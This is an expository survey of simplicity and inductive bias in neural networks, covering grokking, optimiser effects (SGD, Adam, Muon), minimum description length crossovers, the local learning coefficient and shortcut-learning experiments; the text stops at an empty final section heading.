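Grokking is the best-known case of a network learning the general rule late. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2022 after training small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division. In one experiment, the network got nearly all its training examples right within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on table entries it had not seen.

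Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how a network learns to add modulo 113. The network represents numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. It builds this mechanism gradually, while its accuracy on new sums is still poor. Accuracy jumps only when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, removes the memorised answers. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues have proposed that such a network first fits its examples much as a fixed kernel would, and only later changes its internal features.

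This network first learned the solution with the longer description, which was to memorize the answers in its training set. The set held 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and writing out those answers takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule fits in one line of code. The rule is also a jagged function, so spectral bias gives no reason to expect the network to learn it early.

The claim that networks learn "simple first" conflates what gradient descent reaches quickly from its starting point with what it settles on after long training with weight decay. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the neural tangent kernel concern how quickly networks learn features. A short program can be slow to find if nothing near the initial weights resembles it, and training that stops as soon as the network fits its examples may never find it.

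### Adam and Muon

Developers rarely train large language models with plain gradient descent. Adam, long the default optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, works on whole weight matrices. It takes the update that gradient descent with momentum would make, splits it into patterns as in the robin example, and sets each pattern's singular value to approximately 1, so weak patterns get steps about as large as strong ones.

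Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a simplified Muon that does this exactly and has no momentum. In a two-layer linear network, the strength of each pattern at time t is a = min(t², s), where s is its final strength. All the patterns grow at the same rate, and the weakest finish first because their final strengths are smallest. The table gives the halfway times for the robin example. Times can be compared only within a column, because the methods use different time units.

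| Pattern | Singular value | Gradient descent, one layer | Gradient descent, two layers | Simplified Muon, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 2.65 | 0.69 | 1.49 | 1.15 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.69 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| Robin against trout, pine against daisy | 1.00 | 0.69 | 3.45 | 0.71 |

Adam is harder to analyse, but in an even simpler linear network, a common simplification of it behaves exactly like simplified Muon. So in this theory, neither optimiser learns features one by one the way plain gradient descent does.

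Whether that is a loss depends on the data. Vasudeva and colleagues argued in 2025 that the simplicity bias of gradient descent is harmful when a simple feature predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits in which one bright pixel also indicated the correct label. SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon did. At the end of training, when the pixel and the digit disagreed, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon had the advantage, because the pixel was now the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. Gradient descent is biased towards whatever is strong in the input, which may not be the feature people care about.

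They also built tasks that a network could solve either case by case or through a shared rule. In one, a linear network had seven outputs and seven input sources, each source with its own code for the same four numbers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD found a shared representation of rank four that worked for all 49, while simplified Muon fitted the 14 perfectly and failed on the rest. In another task, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD network could then count in steps of −2, which it had not seen, but networks trained with Muon, Adam or its variant AdamW could not.

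The transformer result depends on a simplified setup. SGD also failed to learn the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss used for language models, normalised the signals between layers, or added the extra layers that ordinary transformers have between attention layers. Since real language models have all of these, the experiment is weak evidence that training them with SGD would make them generalise better. This is hard to test because SGD is too unstable at that scale. The experiments show that the choice of optimiser can determine which solution a network learns when several fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues found smaller effects when they changed the optimiser, but they did not test Muon or use tasks designed to distinguish learning a shared rule from memorising piecemeal.

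### What language models learn first

During pretraining, language models learn from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, through 450 saved checkpoints to see whether it learned about classes of verbs before individual verbs. A recipient such as "public" or "family" is likely after "give … to the", while a place such as "airport" is likely after "go … to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions over many natural sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between each pair of verbs.

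Verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated into two classes about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes happened at the same time. A simple model based on word counts showed the opposite order, with individual verbs diverging first. Jian and Manning conclude that the network has a bias towards abstraction.

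Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that the order alone cannot support this conclusion. They simulated learners that memorise each verb separately and share no information between verbs. One learner moves smoothly from uniform guesses to the correct predictions, and by Jian and Manning's criteria it learned classes first in 85 per cent of runs. Another starts with k imaginary sightings of every word, so a larger k makes it less sensitive to each real sighting. It learned individual verbs first in 98 per cent of runs with k = 0.1, and classes first in 70 per cent with k = 1. Much of this is explained by the criteria, which count a class as learned when at least a tenth of the verbs are reliably closer to verbs in their own class than to verbs outside it, however small the distances, but count differences within a class only above a fixed size.

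Jian and Manning's observation stands, but it has at least two explanations. In the robin example, general contrasts come first because all four things share the same weights. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, nothing is shared, and the class difference is easier to detect. A better test would show the model very few examples of one verb and check whether its predictions for that verb improve as it sees more of the other verbs in the same class.

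Jian and Manning also found that grammatical patterns appeared abruptly and in the same order in three training runs. The model learned whether a verb takes an object before step 100, the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. These abrupt starts resemble saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but Jian and Manning acknowledge that how often each construction occurs could also explain the order. The model learned relative clauses around step 950 with verbs like "meet" and around step 1,900 with verbs of giving, so it did not learn them as a single concept.

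### Features inside the model

Ge and colleagues studied internal features in two models from the Pythia family, whose developers released many snapshots from training. They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations from all the snapshots into one shared list of features and gives each feature a strength at each snapshot. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions that encode features also turned sharply. The researchers interpret this as a switch from learning statistics to learning features.

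More complex features tended to reach full strength later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the overall relationship was weak. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5, and the correlation between these ratings and peak time was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing. Some features formed gradually and others suddenly. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) likewise reports clear thresholds in training time, and in model size, at which features for particular subjects appear.

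*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also applied crosscoders to language models and found that features which first detected particular tokens came to detect whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. Jian and Manning found the opposite order, with classes coming before individual words, but they studied models' predictions rather than their internal features. Predictions can fall into two rough classes before any single feature corresponds to a class, so the order in which behaviours appear does not settle the order in which representations form.

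### Models that switch back

These accounts all describe progress in one direction, even if it comes in jumps, but Wen, Wu and colleagues report in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a blog post from May 2026, that progress can also reverse during pretraining. They tested checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, on prompts where copying a pattern and solving the problem give different answers. In one test, the example sums have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, while subtracting gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

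Ordinary benchmark scores rose smoothly over the same period, so the model wasn't getting worse in general. The swings also appeared in the answers' probabilities, so they weren't an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. One further training step on a random document barely changed the results, which rules out noise from single steps. Slower drift is still possible, because the collapse and recovery each took 20 billion tokens. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

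The swings were mostly specific to each task. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples, so that "negative" meant a good review, the correlation across checkpoints between performance on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43. The correlation between review tasks and tasks about a text's topic was below 0.1. A single checkpoint could therefore follow the examples on one task and rely on memorised associations on another.

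Neither the deep linear network nor the neural tangent kernel allows such reversals. In both, training on fixed data only reduces the error in each component, so the network keeps any pattern it has learned. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one dominates. In a small test, they continued training one checkpoint on text from stretches that had favoured either copying or solving. Each selection kept the model's behaviour steady in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text did not. This is evidence that the data matters, but only for one model and one task, and it does not directly show that capacity is the limit.

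Wen and colleagues also checked whether simpler internal solutions generalized better, using several measures of complexity based on activations and gradients. The average correlations with performance were between 0.45 and 0.54. But they had picked the best layer for each measure, and random numbers reached a correlation of 0.4 when the layer was picked the same way. On some tasks, checkpoints that generalized well could have either high or low complexity at the same layer. They take this as a reason to doubt that any simplicity bias is a guide to generalization. But their results count against these measures, none of which estimates the length of the shortest program for what the model computes.

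## Description length and the amount of training data

A network that prefers simple functions may still learn a more complex one if it fits the data better. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both complexity and fit in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the labels, followed by any extra information the receiver needs to recover them exactly. The best rule makes the whole message shortest. If the rule assigns probability p to the correct label, the sender needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that label. This is almost zero when p is close to 1, one bit when p is one half, and about ten bits when p is one in a thousand.

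### When a more complex rule wins

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that trained networks choose between features roughly as if they were minimising the length of this message. With N training examples, the quantity to minimise is

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using p instead of the true probabilities. Randomness in the labels adds the same amount to every rule's total, so it doesn't affect comparisons between rules.

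Take a simple rule with costs L₁ and D₁ and a complex but more accurate one with costs L₂ and D₂. The two messages are equally long when L₁ + N × D₁ = L₂ + N × D₂, which gives the crossover

N* = (L₂ − L₁)/(D₁ − D₂).

If the complex rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, then N* = 5,000/0.1 = 50,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, it saves only 1,000 bits on the labels, so the simple rule gives the shorter total description. With 100,000 examples, it saves 10,000 bits, so the complex rule gives the shorter one. A rule that makes many errors can therefore still be preferred when data are scarce, whereas a single training error ruled a function out in the Boolean experiments of Mingard and colleagues.

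### Two transitions and the window between them

Suppose a network must sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Water in the background is a shortcut feature, easy to use but unreliable, because ducks are sometimes photographed on land. The bird's anatomy is a robust feature, which still works when the background changes, but a rule based on it takes more bits to describe. Marty and colleagues predict that the network will rely on the background until the training set reaches some size N_min, and then switch to anatomy.

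The network may switch rules a second time if the photographs come from several sources, or environments, and the background correlates with the label differently in each. A network that can recognise the source can combine it with the background to predict the label better than it could from anatomy alone. Learning to recognise each source takes many bits, so this switch happens only when the training set exceeds some larger size N_max. This rule may fail on photographs from a new source.

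Between N_min and N_max training examples, the network relies on the robust feature. Suppose the anatomy rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the background rule and saves 0.1 bits per label, while the source-based rule takes a further 20,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per label. The network then relies on anatomy between 50,000 and 400,000 examples. But there may be no such range. If the source-based rule took only 1,000 more bits than the anatomy rule, the shortest message would switch directly from the background rule to the source-based rule at 6,000/0.15 = 40,000 examples, without ever using the anatomy rule.

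On this account, collecting more data from the same sources can make a model less robust. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could act as regularisation, a deliberate restraint on complexity. To use this method, a developer would need to know roughly where the window lies, which requires knowing in advance which feature is robust.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. The images could carry three features:

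- The digit's shape determined the label, apart from noise that the researchers added.
- The digit's colour, red or green, matched the label one way in one environment and the opposite way in the other.
- A watermark, a random pattern in the last column of 32 pixels, came from a bank of K patterns that belonged to one environment only.

A watermark alone does not predict the label. But a network that has memorised all 2K patterns can use the watermark to identify which environment an image comes from, and therefore which label its colour indicates.

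To study the switch from shortcut to robust feature, they left out the watermarks and took three-quarters of the images from one environment. Colour alone then predicts the label 75 per cent of the time, so encoding each label from colour takes about 0.81 bits, while shape predicts it perfectly. To study the switch away from the robust feature, they made the two environments equally common, which made colour useless without the watermark, and flipped 15 per cent of the labels. Encoding each label from shape then takes at least 0.61 bits. Colour and watermark together give the label exactly, because the colours followed the flipped labels, but the network has to memorise 100 patterns.

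The researchers trained small networks from scratch on training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in one set-up and from shape to watermark in the other, at close to the predicted sizes. The researchers then varied the colour noise and the number of watermarks. Noisier colours should make networks switch to shape with less data, and having more watermarks should mean they need more data to switch to watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show because it would be just as high if every prediction were doubled.

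The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate rules, which each use a separate set of features, whereas a real network can mix features. They observed the two transitions on different datasets, so they did not show networks entering and leaving the window on the same dataset.

### Measuring the cost of a rule

Listing a network's weights is a hopeless way to describe it. These small networks had about 850,000 weights, which take 27 million bits at ordinary precision, while the labels of all 280,000 digit images in the source collection would take only 280,000 bits. Marty and colleagues instead used prequential coding, which transmits the labels in blocks:

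1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a random starting point and a training procedure.
2. The sender encodes the first block of labels with the untrained network's predictions.
3. Both sides train the network on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block.
4. They repeat this until the receiver has every label and can train the final network.

The receiver ends up with the same network as the sender without being sent any weights. The code can be very short. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) encoded the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of the length of a plain list, using a network that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on test images.

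Marty and colleagues estimate the description length of the rule alone by subtracting the number of bits the final network would need to encode the labels from the total. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 900 take 0.5 and the next 9,000 take 0.1, for a total of 1,450 bits. If the final network needs 0.05 bits per label, it would encode all 10,000 labels in 500 bits, which leaves 950 bits for the rule. On a graph of bits per label against number of examples, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. For each feature, they drew the curve from data in which they had shuffled everything else, so that only that feature could predict the label.

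Every bit in the code goes towards a label, so it is not obvious that the remainder measures the length of a model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes it as useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. If we kept the inputs fixed, drew new labels for them many times and trained a network each time, some final weights would come up more often than others. An efficient code would give the common ones shorter descriptions. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the remainder is at least as long as the trained network's description in such a code, not counting any bits of the description that only record randomness in training.

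Their proof requires the final network to assign the training labels at least as much probability as an observer could by inferring them from the weights. This condition fails if the network fits the labels badly, or if it has memorised so much that its weights nearly determine them. Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on each model's length. The crossover formula depends on the difference between two lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

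Yang and colleagues tested 540 image networks and found that the remainder had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. Some correlation is expected, because prequential coding scores each block of data before the network has trained on it, so the remainder already includes something close to a test error.

### What happens to grue

Green and grue fit emeralds examined before the date equally well, so the denominator in the crossover formula is zero. Grue needs extra bits for its clause about the date, and no amount of data from before the date can offset them. Any exception that doesn't improve predictions makes the message longer in the same way.

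This holds only if the learner has to spell out the exception. As Marty and colleagues note, L depends on the knowledge the learning algorithm already has among its primitives, the basic terms in which it describes rules. If those terms were grue and bleen, green would incur the penalty instead.

The size of the penalty matters too. A learner that always picks the shortest message would choose green even if grue were only one bit longer. But if grue were three bits longer, a learner that picks rules at random with probability proportional to 2^(−L), roughly like the prior over random networks, would choose green only eight times out of nine. Seeing more emeralds from before the date would not change those odds.

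Under this account, networks can still learn gerrymandered concepts that improve predictions. The watermark rule depends on an arbitrary list of 100 patterns, and the networks learned it once they had enough data. By the same formula, if a clause about one hospital's scanner takes 200 bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per label, a medical model would learn it at 20,000 scans.

### Prediction or redescription?

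Marty and colleagues measure a rule's complexity with the same kind of network whose behaviour they want to predict. On this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Saying that the network relied on colour first because colour is simple is therefore close to saying that it learned colour first because it learns colour quickly.

The theory still makes a prediction that could have failed. The researchers measured each feature's description length when only that feature was informative, and used these measurements to predict what would happen when the features competed. A network that had learned to use colour might never have switched to shape, or might have switched at ten times the predicted training set size. The crossover formula also combines description length with accuracy, so it can predict a switch that neither would predict alone.

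Code length does not explain why the shape rule takes more bits than the colour rule. The networks in this experiment were fully connected, so they had no information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, people could no longer read the digits, but the expected code length of the shape rule would stay the same for these networks. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat prequential code length as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm.

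The total also omits the length of the learning algorithm, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out a complete message would have to include. This length is the same for both rules, so it cancels in the crossover formula, but it matters when comparing learners. A robust feature may have a short description in a pretrained network because the network already learned that feature during pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is why pretrained networks can learn complex rules from fewer examples, though they did not test this explanation.

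One way out of the circle is to measure complexity without using the network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of draws from a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of balls. A model can memorise the urns, or it can estimate the mix from the draws it has seen so far, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but takes longer to describe. The researchers wrote code for both strategies and took the size of the compressed code and data as the complexity, K. Their crossover is

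N* = [ΔK^β/(γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)),

where N counts training steps, ΔL is the difference in average loss, and ΔK^β is the difference between the two complexities after raising each to the power β. If α is 0 and β and γ are 1, this is the same ratio as before.

The formula predicted the switch from estimating to memorising well for most sets of urns, and the broader model closely matched the transformers' predictions, including under conditions not used for fitting. Similar results on two other tasks make it unlikely that the trade-off is an artefact of prequential coding. But the researchers had to fit α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. Program length, an outside measure of complexity, needed a correction that depended on the learner, because the fitted β fell as the networks became wider and the same difference in length then counted for less.

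### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers another measure. It deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, as they do in neural networks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to a single trained network. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own. For small ε, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

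V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is approximately the number of extra bits of precision the weights need when the permitted error ε halves. In a model with two weights and loss w₁² + w₂², halving ε halves the volume of the low-loss region, so λ = 1. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, the low-loss region is a cross with long arms, and halving ε removes only about a sixth of it, so λ = 1/4. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a neural network, it can be much lower and can differ between solutions.

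Urdshals, Lau and colleagues connect λ to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They construct a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions that occupy more of the weight space, which are also the functions that random networks compute more often. When the model can represent the source of the data exactly, the message encoding n examples is longer than the ideal by about λ log n. The length needed to describe the model therefore grows slowly with the data, because more data make it worthwhile to specify the weights more precisely.

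This changes when a more complex solution takes over. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses Watanabe's theory to show that the switch happens when n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. With natural logarithms, if the solutions differ by 500 in λ and 0.1 in loss, the switch happens at about 54,500 examples.

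They compared this with transformers that learned to continue sequences generated by a fixed set of linear equations. For sets of intermediate size, the transformers first learned a general method and then one specialised to the training equations. The estimated λ of the specialised solution rose with the number of equations, and it passed that of the general solution at about the number where transformers began to learn the general method first. The agreement was only qualitative, because with 362 or more equations the transformers never switched to the specialised method, although the theory implies that they eventually should. The theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that gradient descent follows it.

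λ is also difficult to estimate. The usual method adds noise to the weights, lets them wander near the trained solution and records the average rise in loss, so the result depends on settings that the researcher chooses. As an independent check, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more precise weights to stay within that limit, and the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.98) over a long stretch of training. However, estimated λ and the required precision both rose during training, which would produce some correlation even without a direct link, and the fit left out some checkpoints.

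Prequential code length measures how many examples a learner needs to find a solution, while the local learning coefficient (λ) measures how precisely the weights must be set at that solution. The two could disagree in cases of grokking, such as modular addition. With early stopping, prequential coding would assign the addition rule a long code, because the network would keep failing on the next block of sums. The final solution might still have a low λ, since λ does not measure how long training took to reach it.

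λ measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks, not how large it is. Two solutions with the same λ can occupy very different volumes, and the volume determines how often random sampling would find each one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume directly, which also allows networks that generalise well to be compared with networks that do not.

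## Experiments that set two features against each other

Marty and colleagues' coloured-digit experiment belongs to a family of experiments that give a network two ways to solve the same task. During training, two features each predict the label, so the network can use either or a mixture. The researcher then tests it on inputs where the features predict different labels, such as a blue circle after training on red circles and blue squares. The training data favour neither label, so the network's choice shows its inductive bias. The researcher can then make one feature less reliable or harder to extract, and look for the point where the choice changes.

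Researchers can also randomise one feature at a time and measure how far accuracy falls, as Marty and colleagues did by shuffling.

### Easy features that beat better ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In the upper layers of untrained image networks, probes could read colour most easily, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. When the two features were colour and shape, colour became almost perfectly readable, while shape became harder to read from some layers than before training. Training favoured shape over texture in the same way. The order of readability in the untrained networks therefore predicted which feature training would favour.

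Probes reveal only what a network represents, so a second experiment tested which feature it used. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half carried a hard feature, which no single linear layer can compute. The hard feature was based on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. It matched the label 90 per cent of the time throughout the experiment, while the easy feature's match rate varied between 50 and 100 per cent. The network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

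With only 256 training examples, this choice may have given the shorter total description. Going from 80 to 90 per cent reliability saves about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits in total, so by the crossover formula the more reliable rule would not have been worth learning if it took more than 65 extra bits to describe.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported a more extreme preference. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. For example, a single cut based on colour separates white swans from most bears, but fails on polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but is nearly always right.

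In one experiment, artificial inputs had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on the first feature separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. The trained networks used only the first feature. Randomising it reduced performance to chance, while randomising the other 49 had essentially no effect. Networks also used only the digit when trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always paired with a car and a 1 with a truck.

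The networks still relied on the simple feature when the researchers added noise that limited the accuracy it could give to 95 per cent, although any of the 49 complex features would have allowed 100 per cent. A simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, fixed the problem.

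### Setting predictivity and availability separately

These early experiments compared features of different kinds, such as a colour and a texture, so it is hard to say what made one of them easier. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used two features of the same kind and controlled their predictivity and availability independently. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input.

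Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the more predictive "core" feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on yμ_s for the shortcut and yμ_c for the core feature. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and predictivity is the probability that the guess is right:

ρ_i = Pr(sign(z_i) = y)

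A centre of μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. The network does not receive the two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The factors α_s and α_c control availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input but does not change how well it predicts the label. Anyone who knew the two directions could recover both numbers exactly at any setting. The researchers could also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network first, which they call nesting.

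Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because both features carry information. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, which a standard statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, can find:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they recorded the network's answers on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. Let A_s be the share of answers that agree with the sign of z_s minus the share that disagree, and let A_c be the same for z_c. Then

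reliance = |A_s| − |A_c|.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses them equally. Within each class, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, with predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used the features equally would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of about 0.67, so a positive bias does not always mean that a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

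The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it favoured the more available one. It also favoured a less predictive shortcut if that shortcut was available enough. With α_s 64 times as large as α_c and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. In another comparison, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks of the same size with no activation function, which were close to optimal. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce the bias. Nesting had a similar effect to scaling, and networks favoured the feature that had passed through fewer random layers.

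The researchers then encoded the two numbers in images. Each image contained a circle and a square at random positions, with z_s encoded in the circle's colour and z_c in the square's. Size took the place of α. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on these images. When the two objects were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle increased as its area grew, up to five times its original size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. Both objects carried information through colour, so the result is hard to attribute to one kind of feature being simpler than another. A feature's size may also help explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more pixels than the object in front.

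### Why the available feature wins

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in very wide networks. They analysed how sensitive a two-layer network's output is to the scale of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scales. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product α × μ, where α is the feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. Higher availability can therefore make up for lower predictivity. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the shortcut has the larger product when its scale is more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

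The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, because the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that examples within each class lie close together.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the last assumption, which they think is risky because real examples are widely scattered. They study data that forms clusters. In a set of bird photographs, for instance, water birds on water might form a large cluster and water birds on land a small one. The paper defines a feature as an eigenfunction of the kernel, a pattern across inputs that the kernel only rescales. In a linear network, patterns that line up with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them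 first.

These patterns can also have more influence on the finished network. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

w_k = π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that m = 1 and that one cluster holds 45 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent. If v = 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.048, so the large cluster's direction counts for 6.5 times as much. If v = 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly equal. Scatter within the clusters is therefore what makes the imbalance last after training.

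This result is compatible with the theorem that linear networks are unbiased, because the two analyses measure different things. Hermann and colleagues changed the scale of a feature and asked whether a network used it more than an optimal classifier would. Lim and colleagues changed how common each cluster was, and their formula gives the best linear fit to the training data under squared error. If a network relies on the majority pattern because that gives the best linear fit, much of this reliance might not count as shortcut bias under the earlier definition. The reliance can still cause errors on photographs from elsewhere.

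Aahlad Puli and colleagues attributed shortcut learning to the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushes a network to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. One remedy penalises large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, a linear network's boundary approaches the one it would have learned with squared error. That boundary is also biased towards the shortcut, so the push for wide margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

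Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a high learning speed does not guarantee a large final influence. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero increases the eigenvalue but can reduce the final weight.

### When a linear rule loses

By the measure that Shah and colleagues used, the simplest features are those whose classes a single straight cut can separate. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) found networks that ignored such a feature and learned to recognise natural images instead.

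The researchers divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained networks to tell which group a photograph belonged to. They added a fourth channel to each image's usual red, green and blue. They filled it with random noise, then added a faint fixed pattern v for one group and subtracted it for the other. The noise had no component along v, so one weighted sum of the pixels in the fourth channel gave the right answer every time. The photographs themselves were far harder to classify, and a network that used them made more errors on test images.

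A fully connected network always used the fourth channel. The two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-18, used it for some patterns v and relied on the photographs alone for others. They switched abruptly between the two sources rather than combining them. Every pattern was equally easy to separate with a straight cut, so the number of pieces in the boundary cannot explain the difference.

Which feature a network uses can depend on the direction of the pattern, v, relative to the architecture. The researchers calculated how strongly the output of a randomly initialised network responds, on average, to small changes of the input in each direction, and ranked the directions from strongest response to weakest. The convolutional networks used the fourth channel when v was one of the top directions and the photographs when v was further down. A convolutional network responds very differently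 to different patterns because it applies the same small filters all over the image, whereas a fully connected network treats all pixels alike.

The researchers chose the noise level to make the switch clear, so the experiment shows that the switch can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary data. One clear case still refutes the claim that networks always prefer the rule with the simplest boundary. Simplicity here depends on the architecture, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes one step for a fully connected network may be very hard for a convolutional network to learn.

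The claim that networks prefer simple features is circular if a feature counts as simple only because the network used it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how easy each feature is before training the network on both. Hermann and Lampinen used probes on untrained networks, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the responses of random networks. Either measurement could have failed to predict which feature the trained network would use.

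### What artificial features can and cannot show

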